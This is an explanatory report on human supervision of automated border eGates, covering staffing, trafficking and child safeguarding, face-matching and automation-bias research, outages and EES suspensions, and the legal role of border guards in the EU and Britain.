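Some discretion is reasonable, since 12 nearly empty gates need less watching than 12 busy ones. However, the inspectors found only one officer even at a very busy moment, which suggests managers were using the discretion to cover staff shortages. In 2024 the Home Office accepted a new recommendation that included two roving officers for ten or more gates.

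The inspectors also saw roving officers pick up information that a face match would not have provided. One noticed that a passenger eligible for the gates had a passport with missing pages and sent the person to a forgery specialist. Another told the monitoring officer that 35 schoolchildren and two teachers were in the queue, and arranged for them to go through with proper supervision.

### Why Glasgow closed its gates

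Officers at Glasgow Airport told Neal's inspectors that it was standard practice to close the gates for arrivals from Bucharest, so that an officer spoke to every passenger. They regarded these flights as high risk for trafficking.

Between April 2018 and December 2020, Border Force identified 914 potential victims of modern slavery at its locations with gates. Of these, 395 were British or EU nationals, who were eligible to use the gates. Glasgow, with five gates, accounted for 137 of the 395 (35%), while Heathrow, with 69 gates, accounted for 60.

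This is the best available evidence that gates can miss victims whom officers would find, but it has weaknesses. Most flights to Glasgow came from the EU, so one would expect a higher share of EU nationals there. Officers chose the flights using intelligence and questioned the passengers closely. They might have found many of the same people by stationing several roving officers in front of open gates. From December 2019, a specialist from Justice & Care, a charity that supports victims, also helped them. The figures count potential victims, so they don't show how many suspicions proved correct.

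A fairer comparison would alternate open and closed gates on similar flights, with the same number of trained officers each time. As far as the inspectors could establish, nobody had done this. The Home Office's Modern Slavery Unit described the danger from gates as a "theoretical concern" and said it hadn't had the capacity for detailed research.

Closing the gates also has drawbacks. Passengers wait longer, and staff in Glasgow believed that their success had pushed some trafficking to Edinburgh. Selecting flights by origin subjects many honest travellers from one country to extra questioning. The inspectors found that staff at several ports associated vulnerability mainly with women from Eastern Europe, particularly Romania, who are trafficked for sexual exploitation. As with customs checks in Canada, the resulting figures may then seem to confirm the officers' choice of whom to question.

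Other ports have temporarily closed their gates during Project Aidant, a series of joint anti-trafficking operations led by the National Crime Agency. Senior Border Force staff said these operations had identified many victims and traffickers. Yet the Home Office told the inspectors that the operations hadn't led it to change how the gates operate.

In its 2022 reply, the Home Office said it had seen no evidence that the gates had reduced its ability to identify victims. It was unlikely to have seen any, because Border Force didn't record whether officers had found a victim at the gates or at a desk. Border Force also kept no central record of other vulnerable people, such as children at risk of forced marriage. It had agreed to start recording more details, but in May 2023 Neal found that the new system was still in development.

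### Children from the age of eight

The legal minimum age for using the gates fell to eight in July 2026. It had been ten, according to a Home Office memorandum. In the Home Office's *More children eligible for eGates in boost for families this summer* (2026), Phil Douglas of Border Force said the change would free skilled officers to concentrate on people who pose a threat. It could also help vulnerable travellers if managers send those officers to the queue. The staffing at Stansted in 2023 is a reason to check whether managers do this.

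The system gives children one additional safeguard. Under the procedures that Neal examined, a message appeared on the monitoring officer's screen when a child aged 12 to 17 used a gate, and the gate stayed shut until the officer pressed "yes". This reversed the usual override rule, under which the gate opened unless the officer intervened.

The officer then had to judge whether the child was with a responsible adult. At ports with five gates or fewer, where no roving officer is required, the guidance suggested watching family groups and comparing surnames with those of adults in neighbouring gates. But many children don't share a parent's surname, and the officer was often too far away to ask. The inspectors thought any protection from the monitoring officer was likely to be "perfunctory at best" and someone standing in front of the gates could do the job better.

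Roving officers may not find many children at risk either. A Home Office child protection team that visited six airports from 2016 had heard of no new cases in recent months of a roving officer identifying a child at risk, although officers had identified vulnerable adults. The Home Office likewise concluded in its evaluation of the gates for 12- to 17-year-olds that such cases were few compared with the number of passengers. They may be rare, or officers may be missing them, and it's impossible to know which from a count of only the cases that officers found.

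The requirement for an accompanying adult mainly protects a child travelling alone. If the adult is exploiting the child, the pair still satisfy the rule, and both may have valid passports that match their faces. An officer would have to notice something wrong between them and ask.

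## How well officers judge faces and machine results

To stop an impostor, an officer usually has to notice that the traveller is not the person in the photograph. Frontex acknowledged in 2015 that it didn't know how well officers at the gates did this. Psychologists have studied face matching for decades, but mostly with students, online volunteers and staff who issue passports, so their results may not fully apply to border officers.

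### Passport staff in Sydney

People recognise their friends even in bad photographs, and may assume they are nearly as good with strangers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney passport office whose daily work includes checking applicants against photographs, and who had done the job for more than eight years on average.

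In the first test, 34 students went from desk to desk with numbered cards. An officer typed in the number and had ten seconds to look at a photograph, which showed either the student or another student who looked similar. The students didn't know which photograph the officer saw, so their behaviour couldn't reveal the answer. The 30 officers who took this test rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

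Real impostors might fool officers more often than those in the test did, because the genuine photographs were only days old and White and colleagues chose each lookalike from just 17 people of the same sex. But a border officer can also question travellers and watch how they react, which the test excluded by design.

In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs on a screen, some taken two years apart. Together they recognised 71% of the pairs showing the same person and rejected 89% of those showing two different people. The officers took much longer to decide than the students, but were more accurate only when matching new photographs of someone to that person's official ID. On a standard face-matching test, 30 officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% for the general population.

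Some of the officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. Length of service didn't predict accuracy in any of the three tests. White and colleagues think this is because officers rarely find out whether they were right. British border officers complained of the same lack of feedback in their work on refusals.

Other professionals have done better in some experiments. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) cite a study of 204 people in which passport-issuing officers outperformed novices. German passport officers also beat novices in a study by Wirth and Carbon, though longer-serving officers did worse. But in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, Papesh tested more than 800 notaries and found they were no better than untrained people. A border force therefore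 can't assume that its most experienced officers are the best at matching faces.

Officers do even worse when they have to choose among several similar faces. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested passport officers who review about 60 lists of possible matches a day. The officers made errors on about half the lists, a rate similar to that of untrained students. The task at an ordinary eGate is easier because there is only one photograph to compare. The result would matter more if officers at the new contactless gates had to settle uncertain searches.

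### When impostors are rare

In most face-matching experiments, half the pairs are mismatches, whereas almost everyone at a border is carrying their own passport. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, varied how common mismatches were. Participants missed about a quarter of the mismatches when these made up half of the pairs, and nearly half of them when they made up only 10%, according to a summary in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024).

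People might miss rare mismatches because they stop looking too soon, or because they become more willing to accept two faces as the same. Weatherford and colleagues favour the second explanation, since extra time to reconsider hasn't solved the problem in face-matching experiments. Warnings and bursts of frequent mismatches haven't reliably solved it either. Someone who sees mostly genuine pairs learns that a different nose or hairline usually means an old photograph, which is wrong only when an impostor turns up.

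Not every experiment has found this effect. In one, participants detected mismatches equally well whether mismatches made up 2% or 50% of the pairs. It isn't clear why the results differ. Weatherford's group found the effect in an earlier set of experiments, *You shall not pass*. It was larger when the two photographs had been taken further apart in time and when participants were told whether they were right.

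The group then tested whether security professionals were less prone to the effect. In the largest of three experiments, 1,462 people judged 100 pairs, each with a US passport photograph and a short video of someone turning their head. Mismatches made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs. Professionals missed the rare mismatches about as often as everyone else. But only 17 participants said they were border patrol officers, too few for us to learn much about that occupation.

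These results are a reason to worry about the referrals desk, where nearly everyone is genuine. In the earlier example, nine of the ten impostors reached the desk. Officers who missed 14% of them, as in Sydney, would let about one through, while officers who missed half would let through four or five. Impostors at the desk would also be much rarer than one in ten. In the example they are about one in 560, and testing officers at that rate would mean showing them hundreds of genuine faces for each impostor.

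Unlike the participants in these experiments, a referrals officer can question the traveller and may know that the face match failed. How strict she is may also depend on the share of impostors among the people she sees. In Weatherford's experiments, participants who saw mostly mismatches became stricter, including professionals who presumably saw few fake IDs at work. If the Home Office cleared the outdated immigration records that cause so many honest people to be referred, impostors would make up a larger share of referrals, and officers might become a little better at catching them.

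### How the machine's answer affects people

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments designed to resemble the supervision of eGates. In each, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which were mismatches. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved".

In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. Fysh and Bindemann told the first group to ignore the labels. They told the second that most labels were correct but some weren't, so it was important to check each pair carefully. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

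| Instruction | Pair shows | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | One person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Two people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check carefully | One person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check carefully | Two people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels influenced even the students who were trying to ignore them. In the second experiment, students spotted 69% of mismatches when the label was unresolved, 70% when it was correctly "different", and 48% when it was wrongly "same". If officers react as these students did, a gate's correct rejection of an impostor will hardly help the referrals officer spot the mismatch, but a false accept will make the monitoring officer much more likely to miss it.

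In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann tried to build the students' trust in the labels. None of the labels were wrong for the first 140 pairs, and the students were told whether each of their first 70 answers was right. In the final 70 pairs, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones for genuine pairs, and 39 points lower for mismatches. The second figure is shaky because it depends on only 30 judgements, one per student. But it is reasonable to worry that trust makes people more likely to follow a wrong label, since a modern gate is right far more often than the labels in the first two experiments and officers have more reason to trust it.

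Fysh and Bindemann's work left open how the labels affect people. A label could distract them from the faces, or it could change how much resemblance they require. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, separated the two using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made under uncertainty. It uses two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

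c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of genuine pairs that people accept, and F is the share of mismatches they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling genuine pairs from mismatches, and a higher c means they are stricter about accepting a match.

Howard and colleagues recruited 376 American volunteers and analysed the answers of 343. Each judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some saw no label, while others were told that a person or a computer had already judged the faces to be the same or different. Each pair was labelled "same" for about half of those who saw labels and "different" for the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

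| Label | Genuine pairs accepted | Mismatches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels mainly changed how strict people were. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels bias the decision without drawing attention away from the faces. If that is right, telling officers to concentrate harder won't solve the problem. But the evidence isn't decisive. Sensitivity (d′) was slightly lower with a "same" label, and a study of this size could miss a small loss of ability. The volunteers also had unlimited time and saw only one pair of faces at a time, so a label could still distract an officer watching several gates.

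Labels attributed to a person had nearly the same effect as those attributed to a computer, even though the volunteers more often said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone. This matters in Britain, where the monitoring officer is supposed to pass any concerns to the referrals officer. The referrals officer needs that information, but it may make her judgement less independent than it looks.

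People also seem to rely more on the machine when the comparison is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that an algorithm's answer influenced people more when the faces were masked.

### Why people do worse than the machine they supervise

Mueller and colleagues describe five experiments by Carragher and Hancock (2023), in which people compared faces with the help of a system that was more than 90% accurate. Most participants did better with the system than without it, but on average, participants using it did far worse than the system alone. They missed its errors and overruled many of its correct answers, even though they knew exactly how accurate it was.

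Mueller and colleagues then gave 110 Londoners the real output of a system that made no mistakes on the 160 pairs in the test. They told participants that its accuracy on similar tests was over 99.9%. No participant scored 100%, although anyone who always followed the system would have.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) added a time limit by showing 129 American volunteers pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The volunteers gave their own answer, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's.

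The volunteers' confidence helps explain the gap. They sensibly relied on the system more when they were unsure, switching to its answer in about 30% of cases where they had guessed. But when they said they were "definitely" right, they switched in only about 7% of cases, even though their first answer was wrong about a quarter of the time.

When the system was wrong, seeing its answer lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, compared with their first answers. Hua and colleagues had expected people under more time pressure to accept more of the system's errors, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

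Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for deciding whether a border force should remove the officer and trust the machine, because it gives a needless check on an honest traveller the same weight as letting an impostor in. A monitoring officer who wrongly stops five honest people and catches one impostor lowers the accuracy score, yet many border forces would accept that trade. The more worrying result of these experiments is that people also failed to catch the machine's errors, since catching them is the main reason for having an officer there.

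Regular use of technology might also weaken an officer's own skills. In Weatherford's largest experiment, professionals who used digital aids at work accepted mismatches about 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't, after allowing for training and experience. Only 62 people reported using such aids, which ranged from tools for checking watermarks to software that searches mugshots. Their jobs may also have differed from those of non-users in other ways, so the finding justifies further research but doesn't justify withdrawing the aids.

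### What could improve officers' judgement

Most of the Sydney officers had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature, but they did no better than the public. Telling trainees whether each answer was right has shown more promise, though White and colleagues describe the gains as modest. This feedback may not help with rare impostors. In Weatherford's experiments, it didn't reliably stop participants from missing them, perhaps because it kept reminding participants how seldom a mismatch occurred.

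Selecting people who are better at matching faces looks more promising. White and colleagues note that people differ widely in this ability, and that the differences remain stable when they repeat the same test. Officers who did well on the standard test tended to catch more of the fraudulent photographs in the live test, although only 28 officers took both. In Mueller's experiments, people who matched faces better without help also made better use of the system's advice.

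A border force would have to test its officers to find those who match faces well, because people are poor judges of their own ability. Mueller and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.34) between how accurate people thought they were and how accurate they actually were. Mismatches should be rare in the test, since someone who does well when half the pairs are mismatches might do less well when few are. Weatherford and colleagues point out that good matchers may not want the job.

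Another option is to show officers the similarity score. In Mueller's experiments, 54 people saw the score and 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally good at telling genuine pairs from mismatches, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more mismatches. People who saw the score were more cautious when it was close to the threshold.

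These results are a good argument against screens that show only yes or no, such as the one in the FastPass project. The score should be easy to add. But the system made no errors in these experiments, so they don't show whether the score would help an officer catch a false accept. A score far above the threshold might even make an impostor more convincing. Carragher and Hancock had found no extra benefit from showing the score, though their participants could answer only "same" or "different" and couldn't say how sure they were.

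Officers could also judge the face before seeing the machine's answer. Participants in Hua's and Mueller's experiments did this, but neither team compared them with people who saw the answer first, so we don't know how much the order helped. It didn't fully protect against the system's errors, because Hua's volunteers often gave up a correct first answer when the system disagreed. An officer's first judgement would be more useful if the computer recorded it and someone had to resolve any disagreement with the machine's answer.

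It seems practical for an officer at a referrals desk to compare the traveller's face with the passport photograph before opening the code that gives the reason for the rejection. She would still know that the gate had rejected the traveller, but not whether the face match was the reason. An officer monitoring several busy gates wouldn't have time to do this for everyone.

A computer could also combine the officer's and the machine's judgements. Fysh and Bindemann cite a study that did this with separate human and algorithm decisions and achieved near-perfect accuracy. A simple rule is to stop the traveller if either the machine or the officer objects. Suppose the machine accepts 10% of impostors and the officer accepts 14%. If their errors are independent, only 0.10 × 0.14, or 1.4%, of impostors get past both. But if the machine wrongly rejects 5% of genuine travellers and the officer wrongly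 rejects 6%, the rule stops 1 − 0.95 × 0.94, or about 10.7%, of them.

The real benefit would probably be smaller, because people and machines find some of the same faces difficult. In Mueller's experiments, human and machine similarity ratings correlated at about 0.5 for pairs of images showing the same person. A border force could therefore choose software partly for how its errors differ from those of its officers. Howard and colleagues suggest that developers build algorithms whose mistakes are easier for people to notice.

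Rest breaks may help face matching less than border forces hope. In *Face matching in a long task*, Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) found that neither enforced rest nor moving to another desk kept people accurate. Frontex recommends rotating officers to a different task, which might work better.

### How little of this comes from the border

The main experiments differ in whom they tested, how common mismatches were and what the machine contributed.

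| Study | People tested | Share of mismatches | Machine's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues, live test | 30 passport-issuing officers | About half | None |
| Weatherford and colleagues, largest experiment | 1,462 adults, including 17 self-described border patrol officers | 10%, 50% or 90% | None |
| Fysh and Bindemann | 90 students | 7% | Invented labels, some of them wrong |
| Howard and colleagues | 343 volunteers | Half | Invented labels, right half the time |
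| Mueller and colleagues | 110 online volunteers | 10% | A real system that made no errors |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 online volunteers | Half | A simulated system, right 92.3% of the time |

None of these studies tested serving border officers who were shown a machine's answer under realistic time pressure. Students and online volunteers have less reason to care about a mistake, and an officer who knows what a missed impostor could do may be stricter. But the similar results for passport staff and the public in Sydney suggest that we shouldn't expect officers to be much better at judging faces.

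The time limits in Hua's experiment come closest to those at a monitoring screen. Based on the averages Hua and colleagues report, volunteers were about 68% accurate with ten seconds and 63% with two, before seeing the system's answer. That is a fairly small loss for such a large cut in time. However, the volunteers could give each pair of faces their full attention, which an officer monitoring several busy gates can't do. Fysh and Bindemann note that people match faces considerably worse when they have to handle more than one identity at once.

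Researchers have partly filled the gap that Frontex acknowledged in 2015. They have measured how well some passport officers match faces unaided, but apparently not how often officers at working eGates catch the machine's mistakes. In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann wrote that the combined accuracy of people and eGates was unknown. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues were still calling for a study with police officers and Border Force staff.

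## When the gates break down

When a gate stops working, officers have to check passengers themselves. One broken gate sends a few people to a desk, but a national outage can send every arriving passenger to officers whose own computers are also down. Border authorities sometimes also switch off part of a working system when the queue grows too long.

| Situation | Who decides what to do? | What do officers do? | Which checks are lost? |
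|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty gate | Usually the monitoring officer | Log the fault, try a restart and send the traveller to a desk | None, if the door stays shut |
| A failed bank of gates | The duty manager | Manage the queue with airport staff while colleagues restart the gates | None formally, but officers watch the other gates less closely |
| A national outage | The Home Office, in Britain | Check everyone by hand, offline if the network is down | Those that need a live connection |
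| A deliberate suspension | National border authorities, within EU limits | Check the passport and record the crossing | Registration of fingerprints and faces |

### Four faults in two hours

A single fault needn't weaken border control. Dann describes the gates and manual checks as two ways of carrying out the same process, and if one can't handle a traveller, the traveller moves to the other. The exception is a gate that stays open when it fails, like the one with the stuck door at Stansted. Frontex wants officers to be trained to fix simple problems on site, and contracts to set repair times and penalties for the supplier.

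Stansted's gates had four outages in two hours while Neal's inspectors were watching in May 2023. One fault took two minutes to fix. The longest outage put a bank of five gates out of use for about 15 minutes. The duty manager worked with the airport's staff to limit the disruption, and the inspectors thought they did this well.

But the repairs distracted the monitoring officers from watching passengers, and the only roving officer was busy carrying messages to the airport's staff. If one of the three monitoring officers spent those 15 minutes on the failed bank while the other 25 gates stayed open, the remaining two would have had 12 or 13 gates each. Frontex's maximum for arrivals is seven. A manager who judged the response by waiting times would have missed this and thought the response a success. It would help to have someone other than the monitoring officer do the restarts.

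### The British outage of 7 May 2024

At 7.44 pm on 7 May 2024, the Home Office lost network connectivity, and several of its computer systems went down. According to TTG's *Airport eGates back online after four hour nationwide outage*, the outage affected more than 270 gates. Six days later, a minister told the House of Lords that the ordinary passport desks had failed too, and that officers had switched to laptops that didn't need the network and to the Warnings Index, the old watchlist system (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

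The Home Office said it had activated its contingency plan within six minutes, according to LBC's *Britain's five-hour flightmare*. Service returned just after midnight, more than four hours after the failure. IoT Insider's *An error in e-gates sees long delays at airports* reports that some passengers queued for several hours and others tried to find hotels.

The minister ruled out a cyberattack and said the cause was a lack of capacity in a part of the network that controls traffic within the data centres. The Home Office had been modernising the network, partly to make it more resilient, and the cumulative effect of the changes brought it down. Engineers then roughly doubled the capacity.

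This was the third failure of the gates in a year, after one over the late May bank holiday in 2023 and another on 25 April 2024. The minister told the Lords that the incidents were unrelated. Engineers can repair a single recurring fault, but three unrelated ones suggest that the gates can fail across the country in several ways. The timing of the May 2024 failure was lucky because, as one peer pointed out, it happened on a midweek evening at a quiet time of year.

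The minister assured the Lords that the outage hadn't compromised border security "in any way". That claim is hard to assess. Officers could still examine passports and faces, and they had a watchlist. But the Home Office had lost access to police systems, and a laptop without a network can show only records already stored on it. The minister didn't say how recent those records were or which of the usual checks the laptops could perform.

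The same fallback might be weaker today, because more visitors need an Electronic Travel Authorisation, which is a digital record. Without an up-to-date copy of those records, an officer working offline would have to decide whether to believe the traveller.

Outsiders have little chance of settling these questions. When asked to publish its investigation of the outage, the government replied that it never comments on the performance of border systems (Parallel Parliament, *Immigration Controls*, 2024). It had given almost the same answer about the previous year's failure (Parallel Parliament, *Immigration Controls*, 2023). Yet a week before the 2024 refusal, the minister in the Lords had explained the cause of the outage without any apparent harm to security.

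### Switching off biometric registration in 2026

In 2026, several European countries deliberately skipped a check. A visitor's first registration in the Entry/Exit System is slow, and faulty hardware and unstable software had reportedly tripled processing times in some cases, according to Biometric Update's *IATA urges EU to extend biometric border flexibility amid EES delays*.

*Regulation (EU) 2025/1534 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) allowed countries to suspend the system at particular crossing points during the 180-day rollout if a technical failure seriously disrupted it or exceptional traffic made waiting times excessive. A partial suspension stopped the registration of biometrics. Under a full suspension, guards recorded nothing in the system but still stamped passports. According to the regulation's preamble, countries should suspend the system only when strictly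 necessary and for the shortest possible time.

After the rollout ended in April, countries could suspend only the biometric part, and only when waits were excessive. This power was to last 90 days, plus another 60 if fewer than 80% of the files created during the rollout contained biometric data. It expired on 6 September, 150 days after the system became fully operational, so apparently more than a fifth of those files had no biometrics.

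In July the EU refused requests for a general suspension of the EES but acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots" (Corry, 2026, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*). By August, authorities were reporting that they had to switch the system off when travellers overwhelmed it (Macdonald, 2026, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*). LBC's *Fears of renewed queues for travellers* reported that border officials in Greece appeared to have unofficially exempted British passengers. There was little to suspend at Dover, the Channel Tunnel and the Eurostar terminal in London because the French software wasn't working.

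*No more opt-outs for airport queues* (Corry, 2026) reports that Frontex confirmed in late August that the power to suspend biometric checks would lapse. It did lapse, but the suspensions continued. Biometric Update's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* says that at least nine countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Greece, reportedly received informal approval to keep suspending the checks, with no new deadline. Their guards must still create a digital file for each visitor and log the crossing. The European Commission declined to comment.

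The position was broadly the same in late November. According to ABC Color's *Sector turístico pide suspender la recogida de datos biométricos en las fronteras* (2026), Tourism Manifesto, an alliance of travel industry bodies, was asking the EU to authorise suspensions again. It expected stricter enforcement from January 2027 after "a prolonged informal grace period".

Suspending registration shortens the current queue partly by moving work to a later one, because a visitor who hasn't given her fingerprints will have to give them on another trip. Until then, officers have no stored face or fingerprints to compare with hers, so they rely on the passport and their own judgement. Informal approval also makes it harder to find out who decided to skip the check and why.

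### Too few desks to fall back on

Frontex says every border authority must have a fallback in case its gates fail. In 2015 it expected the need for a full fallback to shrink at first, as suppliers made the gates more reliable, and then to grow again once most travellers used them. By then, a border force might no longer have enough officers or desks to replace the gates.

In the layout Frontex suggests, the monitoring station has two passport desks, which could clear roughly an eighth as many travellers as seven working gates. With the 20-second passage assumed earlier, the gates clear 21 travellers a minute. If a manual check takes 45 seconds, the two desks clear fewer than three.

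Adding the other officers around the gates would help, but not enough at a busy airport. Stansted had ten officers in the three gate roles during Neal's inspection. If all ten sat at working desks, they could clear about 13 passengers a minute. If 30 passengers a minute arrived, a third of what Stansted's 30 gates could handle, the queue would grow by about 1,000 people an hour, and anyone joining it after four hours would wait about five hours. Keeping up would take 23 officers. Colleagues at the ordinary desks could help, but they would have their own queues, and Stansted was already short of staff when its gates were working.

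Smaller or planned closures, like Glasgow's for flights from Bucharest, are much easier to handle. Frontex's argument is therefore strongest when the gates at a large airport fail suddenly.

The British outage only partly supports the argument. Passengers waited for hours even at a quiet time, but the desks had lost their network too, so some of the delay probably came from officers working on laptops. Extra desks on the same network would not have helped. In a failure like this, the back-up servers and connections that Frontex also suggests matter more than spare desks.

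Europe's queues in 2026 are another imperfect test. The desks remained, but each first-time visitor took longer to process. Airports and airlines reported waits that routinely exceeded two hours and reached five at peak times, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*. The same article describes a survey by Abta, a British travel association, in which half of the travellers who had used the new system had waited less than 30 minutes and 87% less than an hour.

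Both accounts could be true. The industry's figures describe the worst periods, while Abta asked ordinary travellers, some of whom may have crossed while biometrics were suspended. The airports and airlines want a permanent power to suspend registration, so they have a reason to stress long waits. Abta also wants the flexibility to continue, which makes its milder figures more credible.

Tourism Manifesto blames the queues on unreliable technology and shortages of staff, space and equipment, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES*. At some airports, passengers had to stay on the aircraft until there was room in the terminal. This suggests that some European airports have little spare capacity at peak times, though it doesn't show that automation is the reason.

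The minister in the Lords said that Britain handled over 132 million arrivals in 2023, 90% of them within its waiting-time standards. These national figures show how the border performs on an average day with the gates mostly working, so they don't test Frontex's prediction either. To do that, a border force would need to know how many desks it could staff at each airport within, say, half an hour, which it could find out by running a drill.

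### Whether officers lose the skill

Even with enough officers, the fallback works only if they can still do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. But people lose skills they don't use, and a takeover may demand more skill than routine work because the situation is abnormal.

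Bainbridge also warned that early results could mislead, because the first people to supervise an automated process have usually done the work by hand, and their successors lack that experience. British gates have been in use since 2008, so many of today's officers have probably never worked at a border without them. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

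How far this applies at a border depends on the skill. Officers at referral desks question travellers and inspect passports every day. Others still serve travellers who can't use the gates, and officers who rotate between roles do some of both. But they see fewer of the ordinary travellers whom the gates accept. An officer who deals mostly with problem cases might become slower at routine checks or more suspicious of harmless oddities, though this is a guess.

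Face-matching skill may suffer less from disuse. In Sydney, passport officers with years of experience were no more accurate than newer colleagues, so it isn't obvious that officers who do fewer comparisons will get worse. The closest evidence of decline is Weatherford's finding about professionals who used digital aids, but nobody seems to have tested the same officers before and after eGates took over most of their routine work.

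Other occupations provide better evidence, though it may not carry over to borders. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. If officers are similar, they may remember how to examine a passport but struggle during an outage to work out which records they can trust.

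*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres where doctors began using AI to help find growths. Their detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors also still carried out every examination themselves, so they were more like an officer using a face-matching camera at a desk than one watching gates on a screen.

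Officers are probably most likely to forget how to work offline, because they do it least often. An officer may check passports every week but go a year without opening the emergency laptop. Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular periods of manual control or practice on a simulator. A border force could similarly close a few gates at a quiet hour and have officers process those passengers on the laptops, with the normal system available as a second check. The drill would also show how long each passenger takes, which managers need to know to decide how many officers to keep in reserve.

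## What the law requires of the officer

The European Union's *Schengen Borders Code* (2016), the common rulebook for the Schengen area's external borders, requires only "sufficient" staff, without setting how many gates one officer may watch or how many desks an airport must keep in reserve. It is more precise about what the officer at a gate must do and who may turn a traveller away.

### A guard behind the gate

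The Code's detailed rules on gates apply to visitors whose crossings the Entry/Exit System records. These visitors may use a self-service system if their passport has an authentic chip with a usable photograph and they have already registered or pre-registered. The machine can then carry out the entry checks.

A border guard monitors the results and, "taking into account those results", authorises the entry or refers the traveller for further checks. The guard must refer the traveller if she doesn't meet an entry condition, if the results put her identity in question, if she appears to be a threat, or "in the case of doubt". The guard may also refer her for any other reason. The Code therefore provides for flagged-case review and also lets the guard override the machine.

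The word "authorise" is hard to apply to a real gate. If the guard has to approve each entry, a gate that opens whenever nobody objects breaks the rule. On a looser reading, the guard authorises entries by monitoring the results and letting the gate open. This seems closer to what the legislators wanted, since they defined automated border control as a system that allows "an automated border crossing". An explanatory recital reproduced by EU Monitor also states in general terms that guards need the results to take appropriate decisions. But even on the looser reading, somebody has to look at the results, and a guard can't do that while restarting a broken gate.

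Guards must also supervise the equipment to detect "inappropriate, fraudulent or abnormal use". This includes an impostor using someone else's passport, so catching false accepts is part of the guards' legal duty. The Code sets no standard for how many false accepts they should catch.

Two other rules cover things that a face match doesn't establish. If the kiosk and the gate are apart, the gate must check the traveller's face or fingerprint again, so that one person can't complete the checks and another walk through. The entry checks must also cover the purpose of the visit and whether the visitor has enough money. A machine may skip these two questions only for pre-vetted members of a national frequent-traveller programme. A kiosk can ask everyone else, though it is probably worse than an officer at following up an odd answer.

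These rules don't cover EU citizens, whose use of gates the Code leaves to each member state. A German and an American arriving in Frankfurt may use identical machines, but this part of the Code sets out the guard's duties only for the American's crossing.

### Why a person has to refuse

Under the Code, only an authority empowered by national law can refuse a visitor entry, so a shut gate does not count as a refusal. The authority must give the precise reasons for its decision. It fills in a standard form and hands it to the visitor, who can appeal. The refusal takes effect at once and an appeal doesn't suspend it, so the visitor may have to argue her case from home. If she wins, the country that refused her must correct its record in the database.

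EU citizens have stronger protection under the Citizens' Rights Directive of 2004. A member state can refuse them only on grounds of public policy, public security or public health, and must normally explain why in writing.

The law therefore lets a machine do nearly all the work of admitting a traveller but requires a person to refuse her. One good reason is that a refusal can involve judgements that preset rules don't capture. For example, a country may admit someone on humanitarian grounds even if she fails the entry conditions, and separate rules apply to a person who asks for asylum at the border. A gate that turned away everyone without a valid passport would apply the entry conditions correctly but still get some of these cases wrong.

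The difference also reflects the fact that a wrongly refused traveller can challenge the decision in court, whereas nobody appeals against a false accept. It makes sense to give refused travellers reasons and a remedy, but doing so does not make officers better at finding people whom the gate should have stopped.

A very accurate machine might judge a narrow question, such as whether a face matches a passport, more fairly than a tired officer. The argument for automating refusals as a whole is weaker, because British officers most often refuse visitors over their intentions.

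### Permission from a gate in Britain

British law states the machine's role more openly. Most foreign visitors need legal permission to come in, called leave to enter, and article 8B of *The Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) Order 2000* allows certain people to obtain it "by passing through an automated gate". The Home Office explains that no immigration officer has to authorise this. British citizens don't need leave, so the gate only confirms that they may come in.

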